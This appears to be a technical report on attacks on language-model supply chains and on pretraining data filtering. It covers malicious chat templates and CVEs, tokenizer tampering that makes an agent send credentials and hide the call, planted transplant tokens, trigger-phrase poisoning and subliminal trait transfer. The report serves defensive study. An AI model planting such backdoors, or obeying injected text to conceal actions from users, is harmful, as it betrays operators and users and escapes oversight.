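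llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models from Python programs, took the chat template from the model file and ran it without restrictions to build each prompt. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-56xg-wfcc-g829* (2024) describes the resulting flaw, catalogued as CVE-2024-34359. To demonstrate the flaw, the researcher who found it edited the template of a small Qwen model. When someone loaded the model and sent it a question, the template created an empty file on the computer. An attacker could have run any command that the user was allowed to run.

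The sandbox prevents this by blocking access to Python's internals, which a chat template has no legitimate reason to use. It doesn't stop the conditional backdoor, which needs only a loop, an "if" and some text. Every template engine has to allow these because ordinary templates use them to arrange messages. Code can't reliably distinguish an added system instruction that serves the operator from one that serves an attacker, because the difference is in their meaning.

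Server software has had similar flaws since then:

| Software and flaw | What the attacker supplies | Effect | Fixed in version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| llama-cpp-python, CVE-2024-34359 | A model file | Runs code on the computer | 0.2.72 |
| vLLM, CVE-2025-61620 | A template in a request | Overloads the server | 0.11.0 |
| vLLM, CVE-2025-62426 | Template settings in a request | Blocks the server for long periods | 0.11.1 |
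| SGLang, CVE-2026-5760 | A model file | Runs code on the server | 0.5.11 |

The first vLLM flaw didn't require a tampered model, because vLLM let clients send their own chat template with a request. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2013*, an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, a template with three nested loops of 10,000 steps each would repeat its contents a trillion times, and the server would stop answering other users. Forbidding the template parameter wasn't enough, because a client could put a template inside a second parameter, meant for extra settings, and vLLM overwrote the real template with it. OSV's *CVE-2025-62426* (2025) describes a later flaw, in which vLLM used these extra settings before validating them.

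The Hacker News (2026) grouped the vLLM flaw with those in llama-cpp-python and SGLang as "the same attack surface". All three involve templates, but the vLLM flaw lets an attacker stop a server, not take it over. Blocking access to Python's internals with a sandbox would not fix it, because the attack uses loops, which are a normal part of the template language. The server needs to reject templates from untrusted sources or limit how long they can run.

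The SGLang flaw repeated the mistake in llama-cpp-python almost two years later. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published it in April 2026. SGLang rendered templates without the sandbox in the function that ranks documents by how well they match a query. An attacker first had to persuade an operator to load a malicious GGUF file, so the flaw was harder to exploit than its severity score of 9.8 out of 10 suggests. Once the file was loaded, the attacker's code ran as soon as any request reached that function.

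SGLang's maintainers hadn't replied to CERT/CC by the time it published. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760*, a page the security company labels as AI-generated, dates the fix to 29 April, nine days later. The fix replaced the unrestricted environment with the sandboxed one.

### Edited vocabularies

The tokenizer's vocabulary is another plain list that an attacker can edit without touching the weights. If someone changes the string next to an id, the model still treats that id as the original word. For example, if an attacker changes the entry for " open" to " closed", the café's assistant can correctly choose that id to say the café is open, and the visitor will read that it is closed.

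NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* demonstrates the reverse direction with a BERT tokenizer, in which "deny" has the id 9772 and "allow" has 3499. If an attacker changes the id of "deny" to 3499, the model receives "deny all unauthorized users" as "allow all unauthorized users". The user still sees the correct sentence, and a log that stores only text may show nothing wrong. NVIDIA assumes the attacker can write to the model's repository or to the folder where the victim's computer keeps downloaded files. An attacker who can write to that folder can often do worse than edit a tokenizer, so the redistributed model is the more interesting case.

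Divyanshu (2026), in *Tokenizer Tampering*, applied the idea to agents. Divyanshu works at HiddenLayer, the company behind TokenBreak, and changed single entries in the vocabulary of Microsoft's Phi-4:

- An edit to the token for "://" sent every web address that the model wrote through the attacker's server.
- An edit to the token for a command that lists files turned it into one that deletes a file.
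- An edit to the closing bracket that ends a list of tool calls added a second, unwanted call to every list.

In a longer demonstration, the added call sent passwords and access keys to the attacker's server. The server's reply contained a prompt injection with instructions not to mention the call. The technique works with three common formats, GGUF, SafeTensors and ONNX. Fine-tuning doesn't rebuild the vocabulary, so models derived from the tampered one inherit the edit.

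Divyanshu gives no success rates. A success rate for the decoding step would add little, because the altered string appears every time the model outputs that token id. It would be more useful to know how often the model uses the expected token instead of spelling the same text with other tokens, and how often someone notices the altered string. The file-deletion demonstration wasn't well hidden, since the model named the substituted command in its answer to the user.

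An edited vocabulary is easier to detect than a tampered template if the user has the original. Operators have many reasons to customize a template but few to change which string belongs to an existing id, so any mismatch is suspicious. For a GGUF file, the user has to extract the vocabulary from the metadata before comparing it. NVIDIA recommends checking the tokenizer when the program starts, not only on disk, because an attacker may redirect the program to a different copy. It also recommends logging token-level activity.

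### A harmless token that disrupts another model

In the attacks described so far, the victim runs the tampered file. A planted token can also stay inactive in its original model and cause damage only after a developer copies it into another model.

Developers do this when they combine models from different families, whose vocabularies don't match. Tokenizer transplantation copies the missing tokens from a donor model to a recipient. The string is easy to copy, but the recipient has no embedding for it, so the software has to construct one. Tools such as mergekit, a widely used program for merging models, rely on the tokens that both models share. They first find weights β that reproduce the new token's embedding x_d from the donor's embeddings d of shared tokens. Then they apply the same weights to the recipient's embeddings r:

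x_d ≈ Σ β_j d_j

x_r = Σ β_j r_j

For example, the software might represent " latte" as mostly " coffee" with some " milk" and rebuild it from the recipient's embeddings of those two tokens. This assumes that the shared tokens have similar relationships in both models. Suppose "tea" and "coffee" have the embeddings (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) in the donor, but (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the recipient. A new token that combines them with weights 1 and −1 has the embedding (0, −0.1) in the donor, which is close to zero, but (1, −1) in the recipient.

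Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places*, turned this gap into an attack. A model scores each possible next token by comparing its output embedding with the model's current internal state. A token whose embedding resembles the average state will therefore score highly almost everywhere. The researchers chose weights that make the following sum small, along with a penalty that keeps the numbers from growing too large:

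‖x_r − μ‖² + λ‖U x_d‖²

μ is the recipient's average internal state on public text, and U contains the main directions in which the donor's states vary. The first term makes the recipient output the token often, the second keeps the token inert in the donor, and λ sets the balance between them. The attacker doesn't need to train a model, only to download both models and know the transplant method.

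Liu and colleagues tested all 20 ordered pairs of five models with about 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, using three sets of prompts, and counted the answers that contained the planted token. In 10 pairs, the token appeared in at least half of the recipient's answers on one of the prompt sets, but in no more than 5% of the donor's answers on any of them. When the recipient's threshold is lowered to 20% and the donor's limit stays the same, the attack succeeded in 13 pairs and failed in seven by this standard.

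One donor, Gemma 2 2B, worked against more recipients. Liu, Yu and colleagues designed a separate token for each of 13 other models, and in eight of them the token appeared in over 99% of answers on average. The rate in the donor never exceeded 3%. The project page for their paper, *The Trojan in the Vocabulary*, calls such a token "totally inert in the donor", which slightly overstates the result. They suggest that an attacker could ship one donor with tokens for many popular recipients, but each version of the donor in this test had only one planted token.

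The attacker also decides what the planted token looks like. It could be an insult in the middle of a maths solution, or an inconspicuous tag that identifies the model. A version of the small model SmolLM2 wrote only the planted token, which made the model useless. In a Ministral model, the token appeared in about two-thirds of answers and made up 9.4% of the text, which remained readable.

Common follow-up steps didn't reliably remove the planted token. Fine-tuning suppressed it mainly on prompts similar to the new training data, and it still appeared in more than 87% of outputs on Wikipedia passages. Merging the resulting model with a clean one left the planted embedding in place. Magikarp, a scanner that looks for the rarely trained tokens Land and Bartolo studied, missed the planted token in all 20 pairs.

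A much simpler test would catch most of these tokens. A developer could run a few dozen ordinary prompts before and after the transplant and count which new tokens appear. Because the attack has no trigger phrase, the planted token should turn up in half of the answers. But some developers may blame strange output on the transplant itself, since even a transplant from a clean donor lowered SmolLM2's score for coherent text from 0.999 to 0.778. The planted token lowered it further to 0.624.

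## Studies of filters on training data

A faulty training-data filter affects the model's weights, whereas a tampered chat template can be fixed by replacing it. To measure a filter's effects, researchers train models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text and compare the results. This is expensive, so the models are small by current standards, and most studies use harmless subjects, such as ordinary medicine, as stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

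### How a filter decides what to remove

Blocklists ignore context, but they need far less compute than classifiers that take it into account when the corpus has hundreds of millions of documents. Many pipelines therefore use a cascade, in which the blocklist checks every document and the classifier reviews only those the blocklist flags.

A filter's recall is the share of harmful documents that it catches, and its precision is the share of flagged documents that are harmful. Precision depends on how common harmful documents are. The blocklist of biological terms in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44% in a test where about 36% of the documents were on the target topic. Such documents are much rarer on the web, so the blocklist's precision would probably be lower there.

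The same blocklist flagged 8.42% of the web documents that the researchers had collected for training. Suppose one document in 1,000 is harmful. In a sample of a million documents, the blocklist catches 980 of the 1,000 harmful ones but flags 84,200 in total, so its precision is about 1%. Suppose a classifier then reviews the flagged documents, confirms 95% of the harmful ones and clears 90% of the harmless ones.

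| Filter | Harmful, removed | Harmful, missed | Harmless, removed | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocklist alone | 980 | 20 | 83,220 | 1.2% |
| Blocklist, then classifier | 931 | 69 | 8,322 | 10% |

The classifier keeps about 75,000 harmless documents that would otherwise be removed, and lets 49 more harmful ones through. In a corpus of 410 million documents, about the size of the one in *Deep Ignorance*, this cascade would miss about 28,000 harmful documents and remove 3.4 million harmless ones.

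Lowering a classifier's threshold makes the filter miss fewer unwanted documents but remove more harmless ones. O'Brien and colleagues set theirs at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1 because they preferred to remove too much rather than too little. In the last stage of training, that setting removed 4.96% of the documents, while a threshold of 0.5 removed 2.02%.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to build an open-weight model that lacks knowledge relevant to biological weapons and is slow to acquire it. They used a language model to extract technical terms from 15,231 research papers, which gave a blocklist of 6,178 terms. Any document with two or more of these terms went to a classifier. Because few documents reached the classifier, the whole pipeline added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

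The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They measured unwanted knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice biology test that experts consider a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second version, the model rated each answer without seeing the others. Random guessing scores about 25% on either version.

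| Filter | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, answers rated separately | Average of four general tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist alone | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, then classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The filters lowered the second score to chance with almost no effect on general ability. The multiple-choice score stayed well above chance, perhaps because the models had learned general tricks for such questions.

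O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer had undone earlier safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its processing of a forbidden topic.

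Ten thousand steps is not a large obstacle in itself, since the attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The researchers concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They argue that good training text would be harder to get, because WMDP's data and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. When the researchers put a paper's abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Filtering removes facts from a model but not its ability to use text in the prompt, so a search tool can supply what the training data lacked. Circuit breaking impaired the use of supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues argue in reply that a person with the same search tool could find the information without the model. The provider of a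 closed model could even make use of this weakness by giving only trusted users access to a specialist database.

Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Two other groups removed toxic and harmful text from training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model learns a precise scientific fact from a small set of documents, but needs no special knowledge to be rude or comply with a bad request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly distinguishes broad domains of knowledge from narrower behaviours.

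### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic tried a similar approach on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because guessing gives 25%, so the model's advantage over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Performance on tests of general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly.

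The unfiltered model already had little of the relevant knowledge, which left little room for improvement. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

The researchers had no labelled data, so they had a language model write harmful and harmless documents and tested six classification methods on them. The best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions about what to flag, which had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.96. A much smaller model fine-tuned for the job scored 0.94. But when the researchers used Sonnet to review what the smaller model had flagged, the resulting filter slightly increased the score on harmful questions of the model trained on the filtered data. The small model alone worked better as a filter. Real web pages probably differ too much from the synthetic test documents, so a high score on such a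 test is weak evidence of how a filter will perform on a real corpus.

### Removing tokens instead of documents

If a café's history page contains one paragraph about the founder's heart surgery, a document filter aimed at medicine must either keep that paragraph or discard the whole page. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried two ways of filtering only the medical tokens. Loss masking leaves the tokens in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal also replaces them with a placeholder in the input.

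The classifier needs labels for individual tokens, which are tedious to write by hand. Rathi and Radford got them from the internal features of another language model. They picked 600 features that respond to medical content, labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, and extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker activation. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the whole corpus, which took little compute.

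The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured each filter's effect by how little computation an unfiltered model needed to do equally well. With token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about a 30th. Both filters brought scores on two medical exams close to chance. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine, but not in other subjects.

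A model can learn to refuse questions on a topic even when that topic was filtered out of its training data. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered one and rarely refused ordinary requests. The model with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. The researchers think that a model with token removal only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This would also explain why the filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, a weakness that would make it hard for a developer to set different rules for two filtered subjects.

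When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the labels, even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. Removing more text compensated for a poor classifier if the model was large enough, but it also lowered performance on everything else.

### How hard it is to put the knowledge back

The claim that filtering resists fine-tuning has met a serious challenge. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, point out that different sets of weights can produce exactly the same outputs and yet learn at different speeds. In the attention mechanism, a model multiplies a query vector q by a key vector k. If someone multiplies all the query weights by a number α and divides all the key weights by α, the product doesn't change:

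(αq) · (k/α) = q · k

Training does change under plain gradient descent. The query weights learn as if their step size were divided by α², and the key weights as if theirs were multiplied by α². With α = 8, both factors are 64. An attacker can make this change in a single pass over the weights, with no data or training.

Rosati and colleagues applied it to the *Deep Ignorance* models and trained each for 293 steps on WMDP-Bio. The table gives averages over three runs.

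| Model | Rescaling | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | None | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | None | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | α = 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | α = 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling the weights let the filtered model catch up on the training questions, and a different rescaling made the unfiltered model about as slow as the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance. Their table doesn't fully support this, because an attacker could also look for the rescaling that makes the unfiltered model learn fastest, and resistance should be judged by comparing the best attack on each model. On new questions, the rescaled filtered model was still six points behind, though with three runs that gap could be noise. The experiment was also far shorter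 than the 10,000 steps in the original study. Still, it shows that testing resistance on only one version of the weights can be badly misleading.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make filtered medical knowledge harder to relearn. They removed medical documents from the training data, and after every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. At about one billion parameters, models needed 0.10 million tokens after document filtering alone, 0.23 million after token filtering, and 2.09 million after filtering with the extra steps.

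The last figure is 20 times the first, but it is only about 0.01% of the text that the model had trained on. Only 0.10 million tokens undid the plain filter, whereas *Deep Ignorance* reported resistance to 305 million, but the two studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style, which takes little data, while answering questions requires facts. In Glarou and Jaggi's tests, the extra steps also delayed the recovery of medical question-answering, though by the end of the attack the model did no worse on those questions than one with token filtering. Resistance figures depend on the test used, so they should be reported together with it.

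### Harmful content that gets through

The best-known case of missed content involves LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to captioned pictures, published by the German non-profit LAION and used to train image generators. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it included links to child sexual abuse material. Outside experts confirmed more than 1,000 images, or about one link in six million. LAION withdrew the dataset, removed 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organizations, and released the cleaned version as Re-LAION-5B in August 2024.

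This failure was largely due to a badly built filter. Child-protection organizations already kept digital fingerprints of known illegal images, and checking the list against them before release would have found many of the links. But fingerprints only identify images that someone has already reported, so the check would miss new ones. The re-release also doesn't affect copies of the old list or models already trained on it.

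Removing every unsafe item from the training data may not stop a model from producing unsafe output. *No Safe Dose* (2026) describes image generators that produced some unsafe images even though they were trained from scratch on data that a labelling tool had rated entirely safe. To test whether the tool had missed unsafe images, the researchers rebuilt the data under stricter definitions of "safe" and trained again, but the models still produced unsafe images. Using real instead of synthetic images raised the unsafe share of outputs to 23.1%. A model may be able to combine harmless elements into something harmful, and a filter that judges one item at a time cannot prevent that.

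For language models, the evidence is less settled. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a study in which filtering was ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss, and lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can arise from text that passes a filter. In some subjects, harmful材 text is also hard to separate from useful text, because the same text can teach an administrator or an intruder to find a security hole. Rathi and Radford add that very capable models might learn a subject from the few examples that a filter misses, in which case filtering would stop improving with scale.

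*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) presents a method that does not rely on complete labels. It sets aside some of a model's parameters for the unwanted subject. Only those parameters learn from labelled documents on that subject, and the developer deletes them after training. Unlabelled documents on the same subject changed mostly the same parameters, so the deletion also removed much of what the model had learned from them. When the labels contained errors, this worked better than filtering. The tests were small in scale, such as removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia.

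### Harmless content that filters remove

C4, a cleaned copy of the public web that Google released in 2019, excludes every page that contained any word from a public list of obscene and sexual terms. In a 2021 audit, Jesse Dodge and colleagues estimated that this filter had removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The filter was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people, and many of those it removed had no sexual content.

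The filter failed mainly because it was designed to remove a page for a single word, even though people in different communities use the same word differently. A filter that requires two terms, or sends flagged pages to a classifier, avoids the crudest of these errors. A classifier can still be unfair, because it learns from labels written by people who may also mistake a dialect for abuse.

Newer corpora rely more on signs of quality. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, rebuilt the filters of two of them, RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline. Among other steps, RefinedWeb's filter discards pages that a classifier doesn't rate as English, pages that repeat themselves, and pages with fewer than two common words such as "the" and "with". It keeps 13% of the text. DCLM-Baseline then removes duplicates and applies a quality classifier, which leaves 2.1%. None of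 these steps depends on offensive words, but the filters could still remove more of a dialect's text if the classifiers rate it as poor English or low quality. Mohri and colleagues measured how well the resulting models predict text but didn't measure whose writing the filters had removed.

Their main result is that heavy filtering may eventually be unnecessary. They trained models on a sample of about 670 million tokens from the web and on five filtered versions of it. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with 330 million parameters or more did better on the whole sample if they trained for long enough. Extrapolating to 240 trillion tokens, the researchers estimate that unfiltered data would beat data from a RefinedWeb-style filter once training uses about 10^30 computing operations. That is around 30 million times the computation used to train one *Deep Ignorance* model,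 so quality filters will remain useful for some time.

These experiments concern quality, and a well-written page can still be dangerous. But quality filters also happen to remove some harmful low-quality text, so a developer who stops using them loses that protection.

### A few hundred poisoned documents

In data poisoning, an attacker publishes text hoping a developer will train on it. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

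The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data.

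This changes what counts as a good filter. Removing 98% of the documents on a subject may be enough to leave a model nearly ignorant of it. But if a filter removes 98% of poisoned documents, an attacker who publishes 12,500 of them can still expect 250 to get through, and 12,500 documents is not many in a corpus collected from the whole web.

Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents straight into the training data, so their experiment doesn't show how many would have survived a real pipeline. Long runs of random tokens are easy to detect, and a quality filter would probably remove most of them. Poison that reads like ordinary prose is harder to filter. The trigger phrase is harmless in itself, and if the attacker can choose any phrase, the filter's designers don't know which one to search for.

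Later training on clean text can also weaken the effect of poisoned documents. In a related test, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and the effect slowly weakened over at least 1,700 further steps on clean text. The speed depended on how the poisoned text had been mixed into the training data, but the researchers tested only three mixtures and drew no general rule. Gibberish is also a mild form of harm, and nobody has shown that 250 documents in pretraining are enough to plant a complex behaviour that survives later safety training.

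### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Some training data has an effect that no reader could guess from its content. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 as "subliminal learning". They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. A filter discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same original model on the remaining lists, and the student began to name cats as its favourite animal.

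The filter worked as intended, since the lists contained only numbers. But the teacher's preference had slightly changed which numbers it chose, and a student with the same starting weights learned the preference from them. A content filter can't remove this signal, because no single list contains anything objectionable.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is too fragile to worry about much. LoRA fine-tunes a model by freezing its original weights and training a small addition to them. A setting called the rank determines the size of this addition. They found that the effect was strongest at medium ranks, weaker at low and high ones, and absent when they trained all the weights.

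A preference that a student model picks up from a teacher model's data can depend on the text around the conversation. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, keeping Qwen's default system message in place. The student then mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals when that message was present, and in 12.9% when the system message was empty. Much of the learned preference was tied to the word "Qwen" in the default message, so a change in the chat template can switch such a trait on or off.

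"Artifact" may be too strong a word, however. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models. LoRA is also very common, so a weakness limited to LoRA would still affect many models.

A modified version of the attack is less fragile. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) trained students on short answers to everyday questions instead of numbers. The teacher had a hidden liking for a particular country, person or religion, and filters removed every answer that hinted at it. Students from other model families still picked up the liking, which rarely happens in plain subliminal learning.

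Draganov and colleagues then gave the defenders unrealistic advantages. They told a language model exactly how the attack worked and what it promoted, and had it screen the data. They had another model rewrite every answer. They also trained a classifier on examples of the poison, but it identified the source of an answer only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five possibilities. None of the 11 defences stopped the attack consistently. Better engineering might improve some of them, but screening failed even when the model knew how the attack worked and what it promoted, which suggests a limit to judging data by its content.

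The attacker needs far more control here than in the experiments with 250 documents. Success depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number, and in the main tests every example was poisoned. A developer who mixes fine-tuning data from several sources is therefore harder to attack than one who takes a whole dataset from a stranger. Draganov and colleagues recommend that developers track where their data comes from and test the model after training. Their own tests of finished models sometimes revealed the hidden preference, but worked less well when the preference appeared only after a password.

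## Surveys of tokenizers and templates on public model hubs

The experiments on forged role markers and tampered templates used small groups of models that the researchers had picked. Surveys cover far more of the files that people download. Two groups published tokenizer surveys in September 2026, and at least three projects have scanned chat templates since 2024.

### Typed text that becomes a reserved token

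Yang and colleagues started with the 400 most-downloaded text-generation models on a public hub. They dropped 120 that had no chat template and 24 whose tokenizers wouldn't load without running code from the repository, which left 256.

They ran test conversations through each template to find which reserved ids it produces. They then wrote the markers for those ids as text in a user message and checked whether any became a reserved id. They tried each marker alone, inside a sentence, repeated, between line breaks and in several Unicode forms.

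All 256 tokenizers failed the test, and 255 also failed when the researchers used the function that serving software calls to fill in the template, so the result doesn't depend on calling the tokenizer in an unusual way. Zhan and colleagues checked six markers in version 0.11.0 of the vLLM server, and all six reached the model as reserved ids from both user messages and tool results.

With split_special_tokens turned on, as is usually advised, 145 of the 256 tokenizers (56.6%) still produced at least one reserved id. This Hugging Face setting encodes a marker as ordinary text only if the marker is labeled "special", and 56.2% of the models use at least one marker without that label. Markers around tool calls, tool results and passages of reasoning got through most often.

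A likely reason for leaving the label off is that software often removes special tokens from a model's answer before passing it on, but an agent's program has to find the tool-call markers in that answer to know which tool to run. The tokenizer gives no error when it skips an unlabelled marker. An operator who tests the setting with a start-of-turn marker will usually see it work and may assume that it covers the tool markers too.

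| Developer | Tokenizers tested | Exposed by default | Exposed with the setting on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 59 | 100% | 84.7% |
| Nvidia | 11 | 100% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek | 18 | 100% | 72.2% |
| IBM | 6 | 100% | 50.0% |
| AllenAI | 4 | 100% | 25.0% |
| Microsoft | 10 | 100% | 20.0% |
| Meta | 8 | 100% | 0% |
| Google | 5 | 100% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 3 | 100% | 0% |
| Others | 132 | 100% | 50.8% |
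| All | 256 | 100% | 56.6% |

Qwen has so many popular models that it accounts for 50 of the 145 exposed tokenizers. Without Qwen, the overall rate would fall from 56.6% to 48%. The overall rate therefore applies to a list of popular models, and the share of users or conversations at risk could be quite different. The zeros for Meta, Google and OpenAI come from only 16 tokenizers, and they apply only when an operator has turned the setting on.

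Yang and colleagues also generated 16,415 altered marker strings by changing capitals, inserting spaces or zero-width characters, using full-width letters and applying the four Unicode normalization forms. With no defence, 27.3% of the strings produced a reserved id. The setting lowered the rate to 5.1% overall, but it was still 18.3% on Qwen3.8-27B, where six of the eight markers lack the "special" label.

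Normalization leaves a marker made of basic Latin characters unchanged, so some of the "altered" strings were probably exact copies, and these percentages don't mean that a misspelled marker has a one-in-four chance of working. Filters that search for the markers' spelling blocked every string in the test, which also suggests that the successful strings still contained the correct spelling. An attacker who can type the exact marker has no need to alter it.

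### A second count of the same gap

Zhan and colleagues also worked down a list of the most-downloaded models, but continued until they had 400 with a chat template and a tokenizer that loads without custom code. They encoded every added token with and without the setting and noted which ones stayed a single id both times. From these they selected the tool and reasoning markers by role, because model families spell the same marker differently.

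The researchers counted a marker only if an attacker could add it to the prompt, meaning that its id appeared when a message contained the marker's spelling and was absent otherwise. This rule excludes markers that the template produces anyway, even though an attacker could still add an extra copy in a harmful place. The researchers therefore describe their count as a lower bound.

| | Yang and colleagues | Zhan and colleagues |
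| --- | --- | --- |
| Models examined | 256, left over from the top 400 | 400, after skipping unsuitable ones |
| Markers counted | Any reserved token the template produced in test conversations | Tool and reasoning markers that appear only if a message contains them |
| Models exposed with the setting on | 145 (56.6%) | 255 (63.8%) |
| Distinct configurations exposed | Not counted | 33 of 67 (49.3%) |

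The numbers 256 and 255 are close by coincidence, since one is the number of tokenizers tested and the other is the number found exposed.

In the same data, 49.3% of tokenizer configurations and 63.8% of models are exposed. Many models are fine-tuned versions of others and keep the original tokenizer, so Zhan and colleagues grouped models whose tokenizers behave identically into one configuration. The two figures differ because an exposed configuration serves about eight models on average and an unexposed one about four. The share of configurations measures how often developers make this choice, and the share of models measures how likely someone is to download an exposed model.

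The gap between 56.6% and 63.8% is harder to explain. If Zhan and colleagues had to skip models as often as Yang and colleagues did, they would have gone through about 625 to find 400, so their sample would include less popular ones. The definitions also differ. Only Zhan and colleagues count tool markers that are in the vocabulary but that the template never produces, and only Yang and colleagues count reasoning markers that the template adds to every prompt. Nobody has compared the two lists model by model, so it is unknown how much each difference contributes. But both surveys find that the setting leaves more than half of popular chat models exposed.

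Exposed configurations had between 1 and 19 uncovered tool or reasoning markers, with a median of 4. DeepSeek-V3.1 had 13, GLM-4.5 had 10 and Qwen3 had 6. Llama 3.1, Llama 3.3 and the gpt-oss models had none.

The setting is still worth turning on because it covers every role marker in all but four of the 400 models, which prevents most forged system turns from using reserved ids. On the four models that Zhan and colleagues tested, a forged block made only of tool markers succeeded 18 to 51 percentage points less often than a forged system turn.

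Both groups' modified tokenizers also cover unlabelled markers, but removing the lookup table isn't enough for every model. In Kimi-K2, the ids of five tool markers lie inside the ordinary vocabulary, so normal splitting could produce them. For such models, Zhan and colleagues built a variant that excludes every split containing a reserved id and chooses the shortest remaining split. At least one split always remains because the vocabulary has a token for each of the 256 possible bytes.

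Neither survey looked for attacks, and a survey of model files couldn't detect forged markers, because these arrive in messages or web pages while the model is running and don't change the files. The surveys also don't show how many operators already encode messages separately, as Mistral's library does.

Neither survey covers hosted closed models. A company that runs its own model can reject any message that contains a marker, and Zhan and colleagues explicitly exclude services that do this. OpenAI's zero in the table applies to its downloadable models, not to how ChatGPT handles a typed marker.

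### Scans of chat templates

A tampered template contains the attack in the file itself, so a scan may find it. Hugging Face searched for such files in May 2024, after the disclosure of the llama-cpp-python flaw, and published the results in *gguf chat template exploit analysis* (2024). Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* describes a January 2026 scan for Splunk, a data-analysis software company. Fogel and colleagues counted files and templates in April 2026 but did not report a search for attacks across the hub. The newest scan is by the developer of *c4nary*, a free checking tool, and the results are on the tool's page on PyPI, the main index of Python software.

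| Source | Material | What it looked for | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face, May 2024 | Over 116,000 models, about 46,000 with a template | Templates that run code on the computer | One, a researcher's demonstration |
| Hodgkinson, January 2026 | About 156,000 GGUF files | Hidden instructions and undisclosed changes | About 50 templates worth inspecting, none malicious |
| Fogel and colleagues, April 2026 | Over 1.8 million files in about 180,000 repositories | Distinct templates | 3,130 |
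| PyPI, 2026 | 137,698 templates from 192,032 repositories | Code execution and hidden instructions | 28 dangerous templates, apparently all tests or research |

All three scans saved time by downloading only the start of each file, which contains the template, and skipping the many gigabytes of weights.

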